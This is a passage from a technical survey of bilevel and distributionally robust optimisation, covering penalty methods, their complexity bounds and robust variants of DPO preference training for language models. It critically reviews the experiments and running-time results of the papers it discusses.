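The convergence theory therefore assumes a convex constraint function. Jiao and colleagues point out that this assumption always holds if $\varphi(x)$ is estimated by replacing the inner objective with a linear approximation in $x$ and then taking a single gradient step. The estimate is then linear in $x$, so its squared distance from $y$ is convex.

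However, one gradient step may end far from the inner solution. In the earlier example with inner objective $\frac12(y-x)^2$ and outer objective $\frac12(y-1)^2$, the correct answer is $x=1$. A single step of size 0.1 from $y=0$ gives $\varphi(x)=0.1x$. The algorithm would accept $x=10$ and $y=1$, although the true inner solution at $x=10$ is $y=10$. More steps give a better estimate but remove the convexity guarantee.

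ADBO states a bound of $\epsilon^{-2}$ iterations and ASPIRE-EASE a bound of $\epsilon^{-6}$, but the two papers measure stationarity differently. ADBO requires the squared gradient norm to be at most $\epsilon$, while ASPIRE-EASE requires the norm itself to be at most $\epsilon$. Under ASPIRE-EASE's criterion, ADBO's bound is of order $\epsilon^{-4}$. The comparison is still loose because the two methods solve different problems.

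The ADBO experiments tuned example weights for training data with corrupted labels, and regularisation strengths for logistic regression. With 18 or 24 workers, ADBO reached a given accuracy sooner than its synchronous version and FEDNEST, a competing synchronous method. Three slow workers, with four times the average delay, held up both synchronous methods but not ADBO. None of these tests involved robust training.

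For robust training, cutting in the space of distributions is safer because it requires neither an estimate of the inner solution as a function of the parameters nor a convex loss.

### Penalising the distance from the best inner value

When the two levels have different objectives, the value-function route offers another way to avoid differentiating the inner solution. Let $v(x)=\min_{y'}f^L(x,y')$ be the best inner value. The inner problem becomes one constraint, which allows a small tolerance $\delta$:

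$$\min_{x,y}\ f^U(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f^L(x,y)-v(x)\le\delta$$

With $\delta=0$ this is exactly the bilevel problem, but the constraint has no interior because its left-hand side can't be negative. For smooth unconstrained inner problems, the gradient of the left-hand side is also zero at every inner solution. No finite multiplier can then balance a non-zero gradient of the outer objective, so the usual optimality conditions fail, as they do for complementarity constraints.

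A penalty avoids this difficulty by charging for violations:

$$L_\gamma(x,y)=f^U(x,y)+\gamma\big(f^L(x,y)-v(x)\big)$$

The penalty weight $\gamma$ plays no part in the ambiguity set. For a given $x$, let $y_\gamma$ minimise $f^U+\gamma f^L$ over $y$, and let $y^*$ minimise $f^L$ alone. By the envelope theorem, the gradient after minimising over $y$ is

$$\nabla_xf^U(x,y_\gamma)+\gamma\big(\nabla_xf^L(x,y_\gamma)-\nabla_xf^L(x,y^*)\big)$$

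This formula contains only first derivatives. The outer objective shifts $y_\gamma$ from $y^*$ by an amount of order $1/\gamma$, and the bracket is the change in the inner gradient over that distance. Multiplying by $\gamma$ gives a finite-difference estimate of the implicit term, without the Hessian solves that the hyper-gradient formula requires.

For example, if the inner objective is $\frac12(y-x)^2$ and the outer objective is $\frac12(y-1)^2+\frac12x^2$, the true hyper-gradient at $x=0$ is −1. With $\gamma=10$, the two inner solutions are $y_\gamma=0.0909$ and $y^*=0$, and the formula gives −0.909. The correct solution is $x=0.5$, while the penalised problem gives 0.476 at $\gamma=10$ and 0.498 at $\gamma=100$.

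In standard robust training the penalty has no bias, because the two levels share an objective. With $f^U=F$, $f^L=-F$ and worst-case loss $V$, the penalised objective is $\gamma V-(\gamma-1)F$. For any $\gamma>1$, minimising over the distribution makes $F$ as large as possible, so the result is exactly $V$. The penalty is unnecessary here because the envelope theorem gives the gradient of $V$ directly, but it becomes useful for problems such as tuning a robust model on validation data.

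### How large the penalty should be

A larger $\gamma$ reduces the bias but magnifies errors in the two inner solutions. In the example above with $\gamma=100$, an error of 0.001 in either solution changes the gradient by 0.1. A larger $\gamma$ magnifies random noise in the inner gradients in the same way. It also makes the penalised objective steeper in $y$, so gradient steps in $y$ must be of order $1/\gamma$.

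*Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2023) shows that $x$ doesn't need such small steps. It assumes a strongly convex inner problem with condition number $\kappa$, the largest smoothness constant divided by the strong convexity constant. The error in the penalised gradient is of order $\kappa^3/\gamma$, so a tolerance of $\epsilon$ requires $\gamma$ of order $1/\epsilon$. An earlier method by Kwon and colleagues used the same small step size for both variables and needed $\epsilon^{-3}$ gradient computations, ignoring logarithms. Kwon and colleagues conjectured that methods without second derivatives might always be slower.

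The conjecture was wrong because, after minimising over $y$, the curvature of the penalised objective in $x$ is of order $\kappa^3$ however large $\gamma$ is. With small steps in $y$ and larger ones in $x$, the complexity falls to order $\epsilon^{-2}$, the same as for methods that use Hessian-vector products. If the objectives have additional smoothness, Nesterov's momentum lowers it to order $\epsilon^{-1.75}$.

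Noise widens the gap between the two kinds of method. Chen, Ma and Zhang prove a bound of $\epsilon^{-4}$ when only the outer gradients are noisy and $\epsilon^{-6}$ when the inner gradients are noisy too. Second-order methods achieve $\epsilon^{-4}$ in both cases, but they assume unbiased estimates of the second derivatives with bounded variance.

Full passes over a large data set can dominate the cost even when the number of iterations is small. Zhou and Niu (2026), in *Accelerating Finite-Sum Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles*, reduce this cost by correcting the two inner solutions with small batches between occasional full passes. If the two objectives together contain $N$ terms, their method needs on the order of

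$$N+\sqrt N\,\kappa^{3.5}\epsilon^{-2}$$

gradient computations on individual terms, compared with $N\kappa^{3.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ for the accelerated penalty method with full passes. The result requires every term of the inner objective to be strongly convex, not just their average. In tests on a synthetic problem with 20,000 terms, the method used the fewest gradients at every condition number tried, though its advantage over the best alternative shrank as $\kappa$ rose from 10 to 100.

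For a fixed $\kappa$, the dependence on $N$ and $\epsilon$ is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The best dependence on $\kappa$ is unknown. *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) proves that a broad class of deterministic first-order methods needs at least $\kappa^{1.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ computations. Zhou and Niu cite a stronger bound of $\kappa^{2.5}\epsilon^{-2}$ for a slightly different class of problems. If that bound also applied here, the remaining gap would be a factor of $\kappa$, which is 100 for a moderately ill-conditioned problem.

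Strong convexity excludes neural networks as the inner model. If the inner problem is merely convex, it can have many solutions, and Chen, Ma and Zhang cite an example on which no first-order method makes any progress in $x$. *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation* (2023) allows a non-convex inner problem under an error-bound condition, meaning roughly that a point with a small gradient is near a solution. The bounds rise to $\epsilon^{-3}$ with exact gradients and $\epsilon^{-7}$ with noisy ones.

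### When the inner problem is itself robust training

Tuning a robust model is a bilevel problem whose inner problem is a min-max problem over the model parameters $w$ and the worst-case weights $p$. The outer variable $x$ might be the strength of the penalty on $p$. *Penalty-Based First-Order Methods for Bilevel Optimization...* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the value-function penalty to this case.

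Let $G(x,w,p)$ be the inner objective, which training minimises over $w$ and maximises over $p$. In place of a single best value, they use the gap between two values:

$$\max_{p'}G(x,w,p')-\min_{w'}G(x,w',p)$$

The gap is the worst-case loss of the model $w$ minus the lowest loss any model can reach under the weights $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $w$ and $p$ solve the inner problem. In the cutting-plane example, the model $\theta=0$ with equal weights has a gap of 3.333 − 2.333 = 1. At $\theta=-1$ with weights 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, both losses are 2.917, so the gap is zero.

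Adding $\gamma$ times the gap to the outer objective $f$ gives one larger min-max problem:

$$\min_{x,w,p}\ \max_{w',p'}\ f(x,w,p)+\gamma\big(G(x,w,p')-G(x,w',p)\big)$$

The outer objective can itself contain a maximum, such as the loss of the worst validation group. The algorithm solves a sequence of easier min-max problems, each with quadratic terms that make its solution unique and keep it near the previous one.

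The theory requires $G$ to be convex in $w$ and concave in $p$, on bounded domains, but not strongly so, and it sets $\gamma$ to $1/\epsilon$. The guarantee is for a point that nearly satisfies the KKT conditions when $w'$ and $p'$ count as additional variables. Shen, He and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee in the original variables alone would be preferable. These are the orders of the bounds for penalty methods, ignoring logarithms and differences in what counts as an acceptable point:

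| Inner problem | Exact gradients | Noisy gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Non-convex, with an error bound | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | $\epsilon^{-7}$ |
| Convex-concave min-max | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-9}$ |

With noisy gradients, the bound in the min-max case scales as $\epsilon^{-9}$, so halving the tolerance $\epsilon$ multiplies it by 512. Stronger assumptions on the inner problem lower the exponents to 3 and 7. The method also handles convex inner problems with constraints, which it turns into a maximisation over multipliers. If some point strictly satisfies every constraint, the method improves an earlier bound of $\epsilon^{-7}$ to $\epsilon^{-4}$.

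### Tuning a robust image classifier

Their deep learning experiment splits an image classifier into two parts so that the inner problem is convex in the model parameters. The inner problem trains only the last, linear layer, using group DRO on the training data plus a quadratic penalty of strength $\eta$ that keeps the group weights near equal. The outer problem treats $\eta$ and all the other layers, a ResNet-50 network, as hyperparameters and chooses them to minimise the loss of the worst validation group.

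| Data set and $\ell_2$ penalty | Worst group: group DRO | Worst group: bilevel method | Average: group DRO | Average: bilevel method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 0.0001 | 42.0% | 86.1% | 94.8% | 91.1% |
| CelebA, 0.1 | 85.4% | 87.5% | 93.7% | 90.3% |
| Waterbirds, 0.0001 | 76.5% | 83.6% | 97.3% | 90.1% |
| Waterbirds, 1.0 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 96.1% | 90.9% |

The bilevel method did better on the worst group in every case, with the largest gain on CelebA under weak regularisation, where group DRO fitted the training data perfectly. Its average accuracy was 3.4 to 7.2 percentage points lower than group DRO's, although the paper describes the two as close.

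The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bilevel formulation, because the new method trains most of the network on validation data that group DRO never uses for training. In Waterbirds, the rarest group has 56 training images and 133 validation images, so adding the validation data more than triples the number available for training. The method also samples the validation groups equally often. Running group DRO on the combined data would have been a fairer test.

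The choice of $\gamma$ mattered, as the theory suggests. Raising it from 100 to 500 lowered worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds from 81 to 40 per cent, but barely changed it on CelebA. Taking three steps on each min-max subproblem instead of one reduced accuracy from 86 to 35 per cent on CelebA and from 81 to 38 per cent on Waterbirds. The convergence proof relies on solving these subproblems accurately, so it doesn't explain why the one-step version works.

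## Preference training of language models

Developers train language models on human preferences so that the models give answers people want. Several research groups have made this training robust, mostly by keeping the same loss and changing the ambiguity set. The set largely determines how hard the inner problem is and which of the earlier methods can solve it.

### Direct preference optimisation

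The training data are comparisons. Each contains a prompt $x$, a response $y^+$ that an annotator preferred, and a response $y^-$ that the annotator rejected. An older approach fits a reward model to the comparisons, then trains the language model $\pi_\theta$ to earn high rewards, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The second step has the same form as the KL-penalised inner problem, so its solution is also exponential: the best model gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $r$ is the reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, solves this formula for the reward and so needs no reward model. It assumes that people prefer one response to another with a probability given by the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference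 in rewards. The loss for one comparison is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m)=\log(1+e^{-m}),\qquad m=\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

The margin $m$ is positive if training has made the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. At the reference model every margin is zero and every loss is 0.693. Swapping the label raises the loss by exactly $m$, which makes several of the inner problems below easy to solve.

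Deployment data can differ from these comparisons because users have different preferences from the annotators, because users write new kinds of prompts, or because some of the training labels are wrong.

### Reweighting the comparisons

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri et al., NeurIPS 2025) introduces KLDPO, a version of DPO for KL sets, and WDPO, a version for Wasserstein sets.

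In KLDPO, the adversary can reweight the comparisons but not change their text or labels. The inner solution is the exponential formula. KLDPO fixes the temperature $\tau$ instead of searching for the one that matches a given radius, and it computes the weights on each batch, which introduces the usual small-batch bias. Weights computed from the few comparisons on a single processor would be very noisy, so the processors share their losses. The method adds very little overhead, since they share only one number per comparison.

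The published algorithm takes the gradient of the weighted loss but does not specify whether the weights are treated as constants. If the code differentiates through them, the gradient also contains the covariance term described earlier.

Some of the temperatures in the experiments are low enough to make the weights very uneven. With $\beta=0.01$ and $\tau=0.005$, a comparison with a margin of zero has a loss of 0.693 and one with a margin of 0.1 has a loss of 0.644, yet the first gets about 17,000 times the weight of the second. A margin of 0.1 requires a difference of 10 between the two log-probability ratios, which is modest for responses hundreds of words long. If many of the losses in a batch of 128 differ by this much, a few comparisons get nearly all the weight.

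Like other KL weights, these also favour mislabelled examples. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, address this by adding a calibration weight. Their method, DoRA, first trains small classifiers to estimate how likely each response is to come from the distribution of human-preferred responses. These estimates give each comparison a fixed weight $h_i$, and the objective becomes

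$$\tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{h_i\ell_i/\tau}\Big)$$

The inner problem still has a closed-form solution, and each comparison's gradient is multiplied by $p_ih_i$. In the running example, with losses 1, 2 and 4 and $\tau=1$, reducing the third comparison's calibration weight from 1 to 0.25 while the others stay at 1 lowers its multiplier from 0.844 to 0.053. However, the objective is now the worst case of a rescaled loss rather than of the DPO loss itself. The classifiers also learn from the dataset's labels, treating chosen responses as positive examples, so systematic labelling errors can mislead them too.

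DoRA's extra computation comes mainly from training one classifier for each source of responses. On HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, DoRA raised DPO's win rate from 72.9 to 75.4 per cent with the Llama-3.1-8B model. With Mistral-7B the gain was 0.6 points, less than the reported variation of about 1.6. Robust DPO, which corrects for a known rate of flipped labels, did better there, with a win rate of 77.8 per cent against DoRA's 75.4. The comparison doesn't include a version with KL weights alone, so it doesn't separate the effect of calibration from that of the KL set.

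### Moving the comparisons

WDPO, the second method of Xu and colleagues, lets the adversary alter the comparisons themselves. Because text consists of discrete tokens, the algorithm works with embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. An altered embedding need not correspond to any real text, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the transport cost may not match people's sense of which texts are similar.

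WDPO replaces the search for the worst alterations with a penalty on the gradient of each loss with respect to the embeddings. When the radius is small, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i+\rho\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The theory behind this formula requires the radius to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the data set grows.

The WDPO code makes a further approximation by dropping the square root and adding $\rho\|\nabla_z\ell_i\|^2$ to each loss, because each processor handles too few comparisons to estimate the average under the root reliably. Xu and colleagues justify this as an upper bound, but a number exceeds its square root only if it is above 1. If the mean squared gradient is 0.25, the penalty falls from $0.5\rho$ to $0.25\rho$. The penalty also doesn't account for flipped labels, because a label can't change gradually.

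Every WDPO step needs two gradient computations, one for the penalty and one for the parameters. Because of the extra computation, Xu and colleagues left WDPO out of their tests on the largest model.

In a controlled test, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then moved the evaluation towards anger. DPO did best near the training preferences and deteriorated as the shift grew, while both robust methods stayed stable. They also trained Llama models with labels from a reward model, ArmoRM, and tested them on the Open LLM Leaderboard. These are some of the scores, out of 1:

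| Model and method | Following instructions | Hard mathematics | Multistep reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO stopped early | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| 1B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.05$) | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 1B, WDPO ($\rho=0.01$) | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 3B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.005$) | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 3B, WDPO ($\rho=0.005$) | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
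| 8B, KLDPO ($\tau=0.01$) | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO improved instruction following at every model size, but it lowered the 8B model's multistep reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. DPO's mathematics results are suspicious because the 8B model did worse than the 1B model. The table can't show whether reweighting the data is better than moving it, because KLDPO and WDPO differ in their approximations as well as their ambiguity sets.

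### Changing only the label probability

*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that both of these sets protect against too much. Developers largely control which prompts and responses enter the data, but collecting more data doesn't remove disagreement or inconsistency among annotators. The paper's method, DPO-PRO, therefore keeps the prompts and responses fixed and lets the adversary change only the probability $q$ that people prefer the first response in each pair to the second.

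Let $p$ be the altered probability. The chi-squared divergence between two distributions over two outcomes is

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q}+\frac{(p-q)^2}{1-q}=\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Requiring this to be at most $\rho$ limits $p$ to an interval around $q$. The expected loss is $p\,\ell_1+(1-p)\,\ell_{-1}$, where $\ell_1$ is the loss if people prefer the first response and $\ell_{-1}$ the loss if they prefer the second. This is linear in $p$, so the worst case is at one end of the interval:

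$$p^*=q\pm\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},\quad\text{clipped to }[0,1]$$

The sign is plus if $\ell_1\ge\ell_{-1}$ and minus otherwise. For $q=0.9$ and $\rho=0.04$, the square root is $\sqrt{0.04\times0.09}=0.06$. The adversary therefore lowers the first response's probability from 0.9 to 0.84 if the model favours that response, and raises it to 0.96 if the model favours the second.

The robust loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus $0.06|m|$, where $m$ is the margin of the first response over the second. The added term penalises confident predictions. At $q=0.9$, the target margin is $\log(0.9/0.1)=2.20$ in ordinary training and $\log(0.84/0.16)=1.66$ in robust training. For a weaker preference, $q=0.6$, the worst-case probability is 0.502, so the target margin is almost zero.

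The solution is exact and needs only a square root for each comparison, given the losses that DPO already computes. By the envelope theorem, the algorithm can hold $p^*$ fixed when computing the gradient, except at $m=0$, where $\ell_1=\ell_{-1}$ and the penalty has a kink. Every comparison starts at $m=0$ if training begins at the reference model. Small batches introduce no bias because each comparison has its own set and no budget is shared across the data.

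DPO-PRO requires a measure of how certain each label is. If the data contain only a yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the interval shrinks to a point and the method becomes ordinary DPO. Kim, Verma and colleagues suggest estimating $q$ from several annotators, a reward model or repeated judgments by a language model. Another option is to replace a label of 1 with $1-\epsilon$.

They trained the Phi-3-mini model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 60,000 comparisons, with different amounts of label noise. Dr.DPO is an earlier robust version aimed at noisy data. The table gives win rates against the responses chosen in the data, according to a reward model:

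| Method | No noise | 30% label flips | 60% label flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.008$ | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.03$ | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, $\rho=0.1$ | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

The paper's text claims that DPO-PRO does best at every noise level on this measure, but at 30 per cent noise it did worse than both alternatives. The three radii use the same solution method, so comparing them isolates the effect of the set's size. A larger radius lowered the score by 5.4 points without noise and raised it by 2 points under the heaviest noise. When a language model judged the answers instead, DPO-PRO did worse than both alternatives at the two lower noise levels and better only at 60 per cent.

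A second experiment used data from ARMMAN, a non-profit that runs a maternal health programme in India. A Llama 3 model wrote reward functions to guide how a limited number of calls from health workers were allocated. Without added noise, DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, DPO fell to 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9 per cent. Robustness can limit the damage from noise, but it doesn't explain why DPO-PRO's score nearly doubled when noise was added, so these results may vary a lot between runs.

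### Finding the worst ranking by sorting

Annotators often rank several responses to the same prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt and responses fixed and lets the adversary move up to a fraction $\rho$ of the probability from the observed ranking to other rankings. $K$ responses have $K!$ possible rankings, but the worst one is easy to find.

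Give response $j$ the score $g_j=\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x))$. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends DPO's preference model to rankings, chooses the top response from the full list, the next from those that remain, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to $e^{g_j}$. If the subscripts now give the order of the ranking, its loss is

$$\sum_{i=1}^K\log\Big(\sum_{j\ge i}e^{g_j}\Big)-\sum_{i=1}^Kg_i$$

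The second sum is the same for every ranking. Each logarithm includes only the responses not yet placed, so the loss is highest when the high-scoring responses are placed last. Sorting the scores from lowest to highest therefore gives the worst ranking, and takes time proportional to $K\log K$.

For example, if three responses have scores of 2, 1 and 0, ranking them in that order gives a loss of 0.721 and the reverse order gives 3.721. If the first ranking is observed and $\rho=0.05$, the robust loss is $0.95\times0.721+0.05\times3.721=0.871$. This solution is also exact, and it needs no extra passes through the model.

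Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt. They corrupted some training rankings by swapping the two most closely rated neighbours, or by moving a worse response to the top. They also reran KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO, a version of DPO with a total variation set over the data, in the same code. The scores below are for the 8B model and measure agreement with clean rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no correlation:

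| Training rankings | DPO | TV-DR-DPO | KLDPO | Listwise, $\rho=0$ | Listwise, $\rho=0.05$ | Listwise, $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% with close neighbours swapped | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| All with close neighbours swapped | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% with a wrong top response | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
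| All with a wrong top response | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The column with $\rho=0$ is the same method without an adversary. Because the inner solution is exact, comparing this column with the robust ones isolates the effect of the ambiguity set. At $\rho=0.05$, robustness lowered the score by 0.015 on clean rankings and raised it by 0.005 to 0.043 on corrupted ones. At $\rho=0.1$, it lowered the score in every row. Switching from pairs to full rankings raised the score on clean data by 0.046, more than robustness did in any row. With the 0.6B model, however, plain DPO had the highest score on clean rankings.

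In an online version, the model generates its own responses during training and a reward model ranks them. The nominal distribution then depends on the model's parameters, so holding the worst ranking fixed no longer gives the full gradient. The gradient in the paper's theory has an extra term for how the parameters affect which responses the model generates.

With four responses per prompt, the 8B model beat its starting version on 65.6 per cent of prompts at $\rho=0$, 65.2 per cent at $\rho=0.02$ and 71.9 per cent at $\rho=0.05$, according to the reward model. The benefit therefore depends on tuning the radius $\rho$. GPT-4, which was not used to rank the training responses, preferred the robust model's answer to the data set's chosen response 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 23.8 per cent for the non-robust version.

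### Combining groups, prompts and labels

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three sets in one objective. The adversary may change the proportions of different groups, the prompts within each group, and the labels, with a separate radius for each. Since its choice at one level doesn't restrict its choices at the others, the inner problem splits into three parts, and TPO solves each differently:

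- **Labels:** The adversary may flip up to a fraction $\rho$ of each label's probability. The exact worst-case loss is $\ell+\rho\max\{0,m\}$.
- **Prompts:** Several steps of gradient ascent alter each prompt's embedding, with a fixed penalty on the squared distance and a cap on each move. This search is approximate.
- **Groups:** One group DRO update per training step adjusts the group weights, and a projection keeps them near the training proportions.

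For two responses, the label formula is the same as the listwise one, although Jian and Yang start from a Wasserstein distance and Wu and colleagues from total variation. With only two labels, a bound on either distance limits the probability that the label is flipped. The DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, whereas this loss is lowest at a margin of $\log((1-\rho)/\rho)$, which is 2.94 at $\rho=0.05$.

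The label and group updates add little computation, but the prompt search adds much more because each ascent step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

Jian and Yang built a test from a data set of emotional texts, with six groups that a clustering algorithm found. They replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, changed the group proportions and shifted the preferences, first separately and then together. These are the percentages of preferences that Qwen2.5-0.5B predicted correctly:

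| Method | No shift: average | No shift: worst group | All shifts: average | All shifts: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9 | 77.8 | 82.6 | 76.4 |
| WDPO | 84.9 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 78.8 |
| TPO, groups only | 84.9 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 76.1 |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 79.7 |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6 | 78.3 | 83.2 | 76.1 |
| TPO, all three | 87.0 | 85.1 | 85.3 | 79.9 |

Among the single-level versions, protecting against changed prompts gave most of the improvement under the combined shift, and group weights alone did slightly worse than DPO. However, each part of the set has its own solution method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the part from the effect of the method. With Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO and Dr.DPO had lower average accuracy than plain DPO, both with no shift and under every kind of shift.

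Jian and Yang also deliberately flipped some training labels. Robust DPO did best when the flips were random, as expected from its design. When an attacker flipped the clearest preferences, Dr.DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO was best at higher ones.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, most differences between TPO and DPO were below one point. The clearest gain was in following instructions, where the 8B model's score rose from 75.4 to 79.6 per cent at a label radius of 0.005. With the radius set to zero, it scored 77.6 per cent, so the label set accounts for about half of the gain.

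A weak DPO baseline may explain much of KLDPO's apparent advantage on the 8B model. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base model, Xu and colleagues' DPO scored 62 per cent on instructions and 3 per cent on mathematics, while Jian and Yang's plain DPO scored 75.4 and 19.5 per cent. KLDPO's best scores on those tasks were 75 and 24 per cent. The two groups used different training data and settings, which limits the comparison. On the 3B model, KLDPO still leads Jian and Yang's DPO on instructions by 74 to 61.5 per cent.

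### Separating the set from the solution method

Changing the ambiguity set usually means changing the algorithm too. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) applies three sets to REBEL, which trains the model by regression on differences in reward. The Wasserstein version uses a gradient penalty, the KL version reweights examples, and the chi-squared version solves a one-dimensional dual problem. The paper reports better results than earlier robust methods, but differences between its three versions could come from either the set or the solver.

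Xu and colleagues had proved that the parameter error of KLDPO and WDPO falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for DPO. Sahu and Wells prove the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for both robust methods under their assumptions, so the slower rate came from the original analysis, not from the ambiguity sets.

The nearest the experiments come to a direct comparison of two solvers is WDPO against the prompts-only version of TPO. Both alter embeddings, but WDPO uses a gradient penalty and TPO searches by gradient ascent. Under the combined shift, TPO scored only 0.2 points higher on average and 0.9 points higher in the worst group. Even here, the solver may not be the only difference, because WDPO may alter the responses as well as the prompts.

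The tests by Wu and colleagues come closer to comparing two sets, since KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO share their data, loss and code, although their solvers still differ. On the 8B model, the two methods differed by at most 0.007 on clean rankings and on rankings with neighbouring responses swapped, but by 0.040 when every ranking had a wrong top response. A direct test of the solver would keep the KL set and compare KLDPO's fixed temperature with a search for the temperature that matches the radius.

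## Measured running times and the choice of method

A fair comparison of two solution methods keeps the loss, the data and the ambiguity set the same. Few preference-training experiments do this, but several studies of linear models and planning problems do. In these studies, specialised methods are usually faster than general-purpose solvers on large problems, sometimes by a factor of several hundred. Part of that difference can come from how the programmer writes the problem down.

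### The "dro" library

In *DRO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) present dro, an open-source Python library with 14 robust formulations. It trains linear and kernel models by passing a convex program to a general-purpose solver through the modelling tool CVXPY, which gives an exact or nearly exact result. (A kernel model is linear in features that measure how similar examples are to each other.) It trains tree ensembles and neural networks only approximately, and only for Wasserstein and divergence-based sets.

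They timed seven formulations with and without the library's accelerations. These are the average times in seconds:

| Ambiguity set | 1,000 examples: plain | 1,000 examples: accelerated | 10,000 examples: plain | 10,000 examples: accelerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 1.84 | 0.18 | 32.2 | 2.25 |
| Total variation | 4.03 | 0.08 | 44.7 | 0.94 |
| Transport with moment constraints | 13.1 | 0.76 | 351 | 11.4 |
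| KL combined with small data shifts | 22.0 | 0.21 | 901 | 2.63 |
| Outlier-robust Wasserstein | 114 | 11.8 | 9,977 | 141 |
| CVaR over the inputs only | 40.8 | 0.14 | over 7,200 | 2.68 |
| Kernel distance | 261 | 0.76 | over 7,200 | 31.2 |

Liu and colleagues give neither the hardware nor the number of features, so the ratios are more informative than the times themselves.

One of the library's speedups leaves the problem unchanged. A simple program for the KL ball adds one constraint per training example in a Python loop, and CVXPY has to process each one separately. The library creates all the constraints in a single expression. This difference appears to explain the whole speedup for the KL ball, which is 14-fold at 10,000 examples.

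Other accelerations change the problem. The original program for CVaR over the inputs has a variable for every pair of training examples, or 100 million at 10,000 examples. The library keeps only the row and column totals, 20,000 numbers, and uses distances between near neighbours. The more than 2,600-fold speed-up is therefore measured between two different problems.

For the kernel distance, the library keeps a random subset of the constraints and approximates the similarities between examples. The program minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so leaving out constraints can make the reported loss too low. The timings come without the objective values that would show how large these errors are.

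Without acceleration, three formulations became impractical at 10,000 examples. The outlier-robust Wasserstein set took 2.8 hours, and the last two sets in the table took more than two hours each. Liu and colleagues also consider exact solutions of popular Wasserstein formulations impractical for large-scale machine learning, even with linear models, but the seven formulations they timed don't include the standard Wasserstein ball.

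### Wasserstein logistic regression, 2019 to 2021

Older studies cover the standard ball. Their absolute times are out of date because solvers and computers have changed, but they show how running time grows with the amount of data.

Li, Huang and So (2019), in *A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, let the adversary move inputs and also flip labels, at a cost of $\kappa$ per flip. Flipping the label of example $i$ raises its logistic loss by its margin $m_i=y_i\theta^\top x_i$. The robust problem is

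$$\min_{\theta,\lambda}\ \lambda\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\ell_i+\max\{0,\,m_i-\lambda\kappa\}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\theta\|_*\le\lambda$$

If $\kappa$ is infinite, the extra terms vanish, leaving only the norm penalty. Otherwise, each example adds a kink that depends on $\theta$ and $\lambda$.

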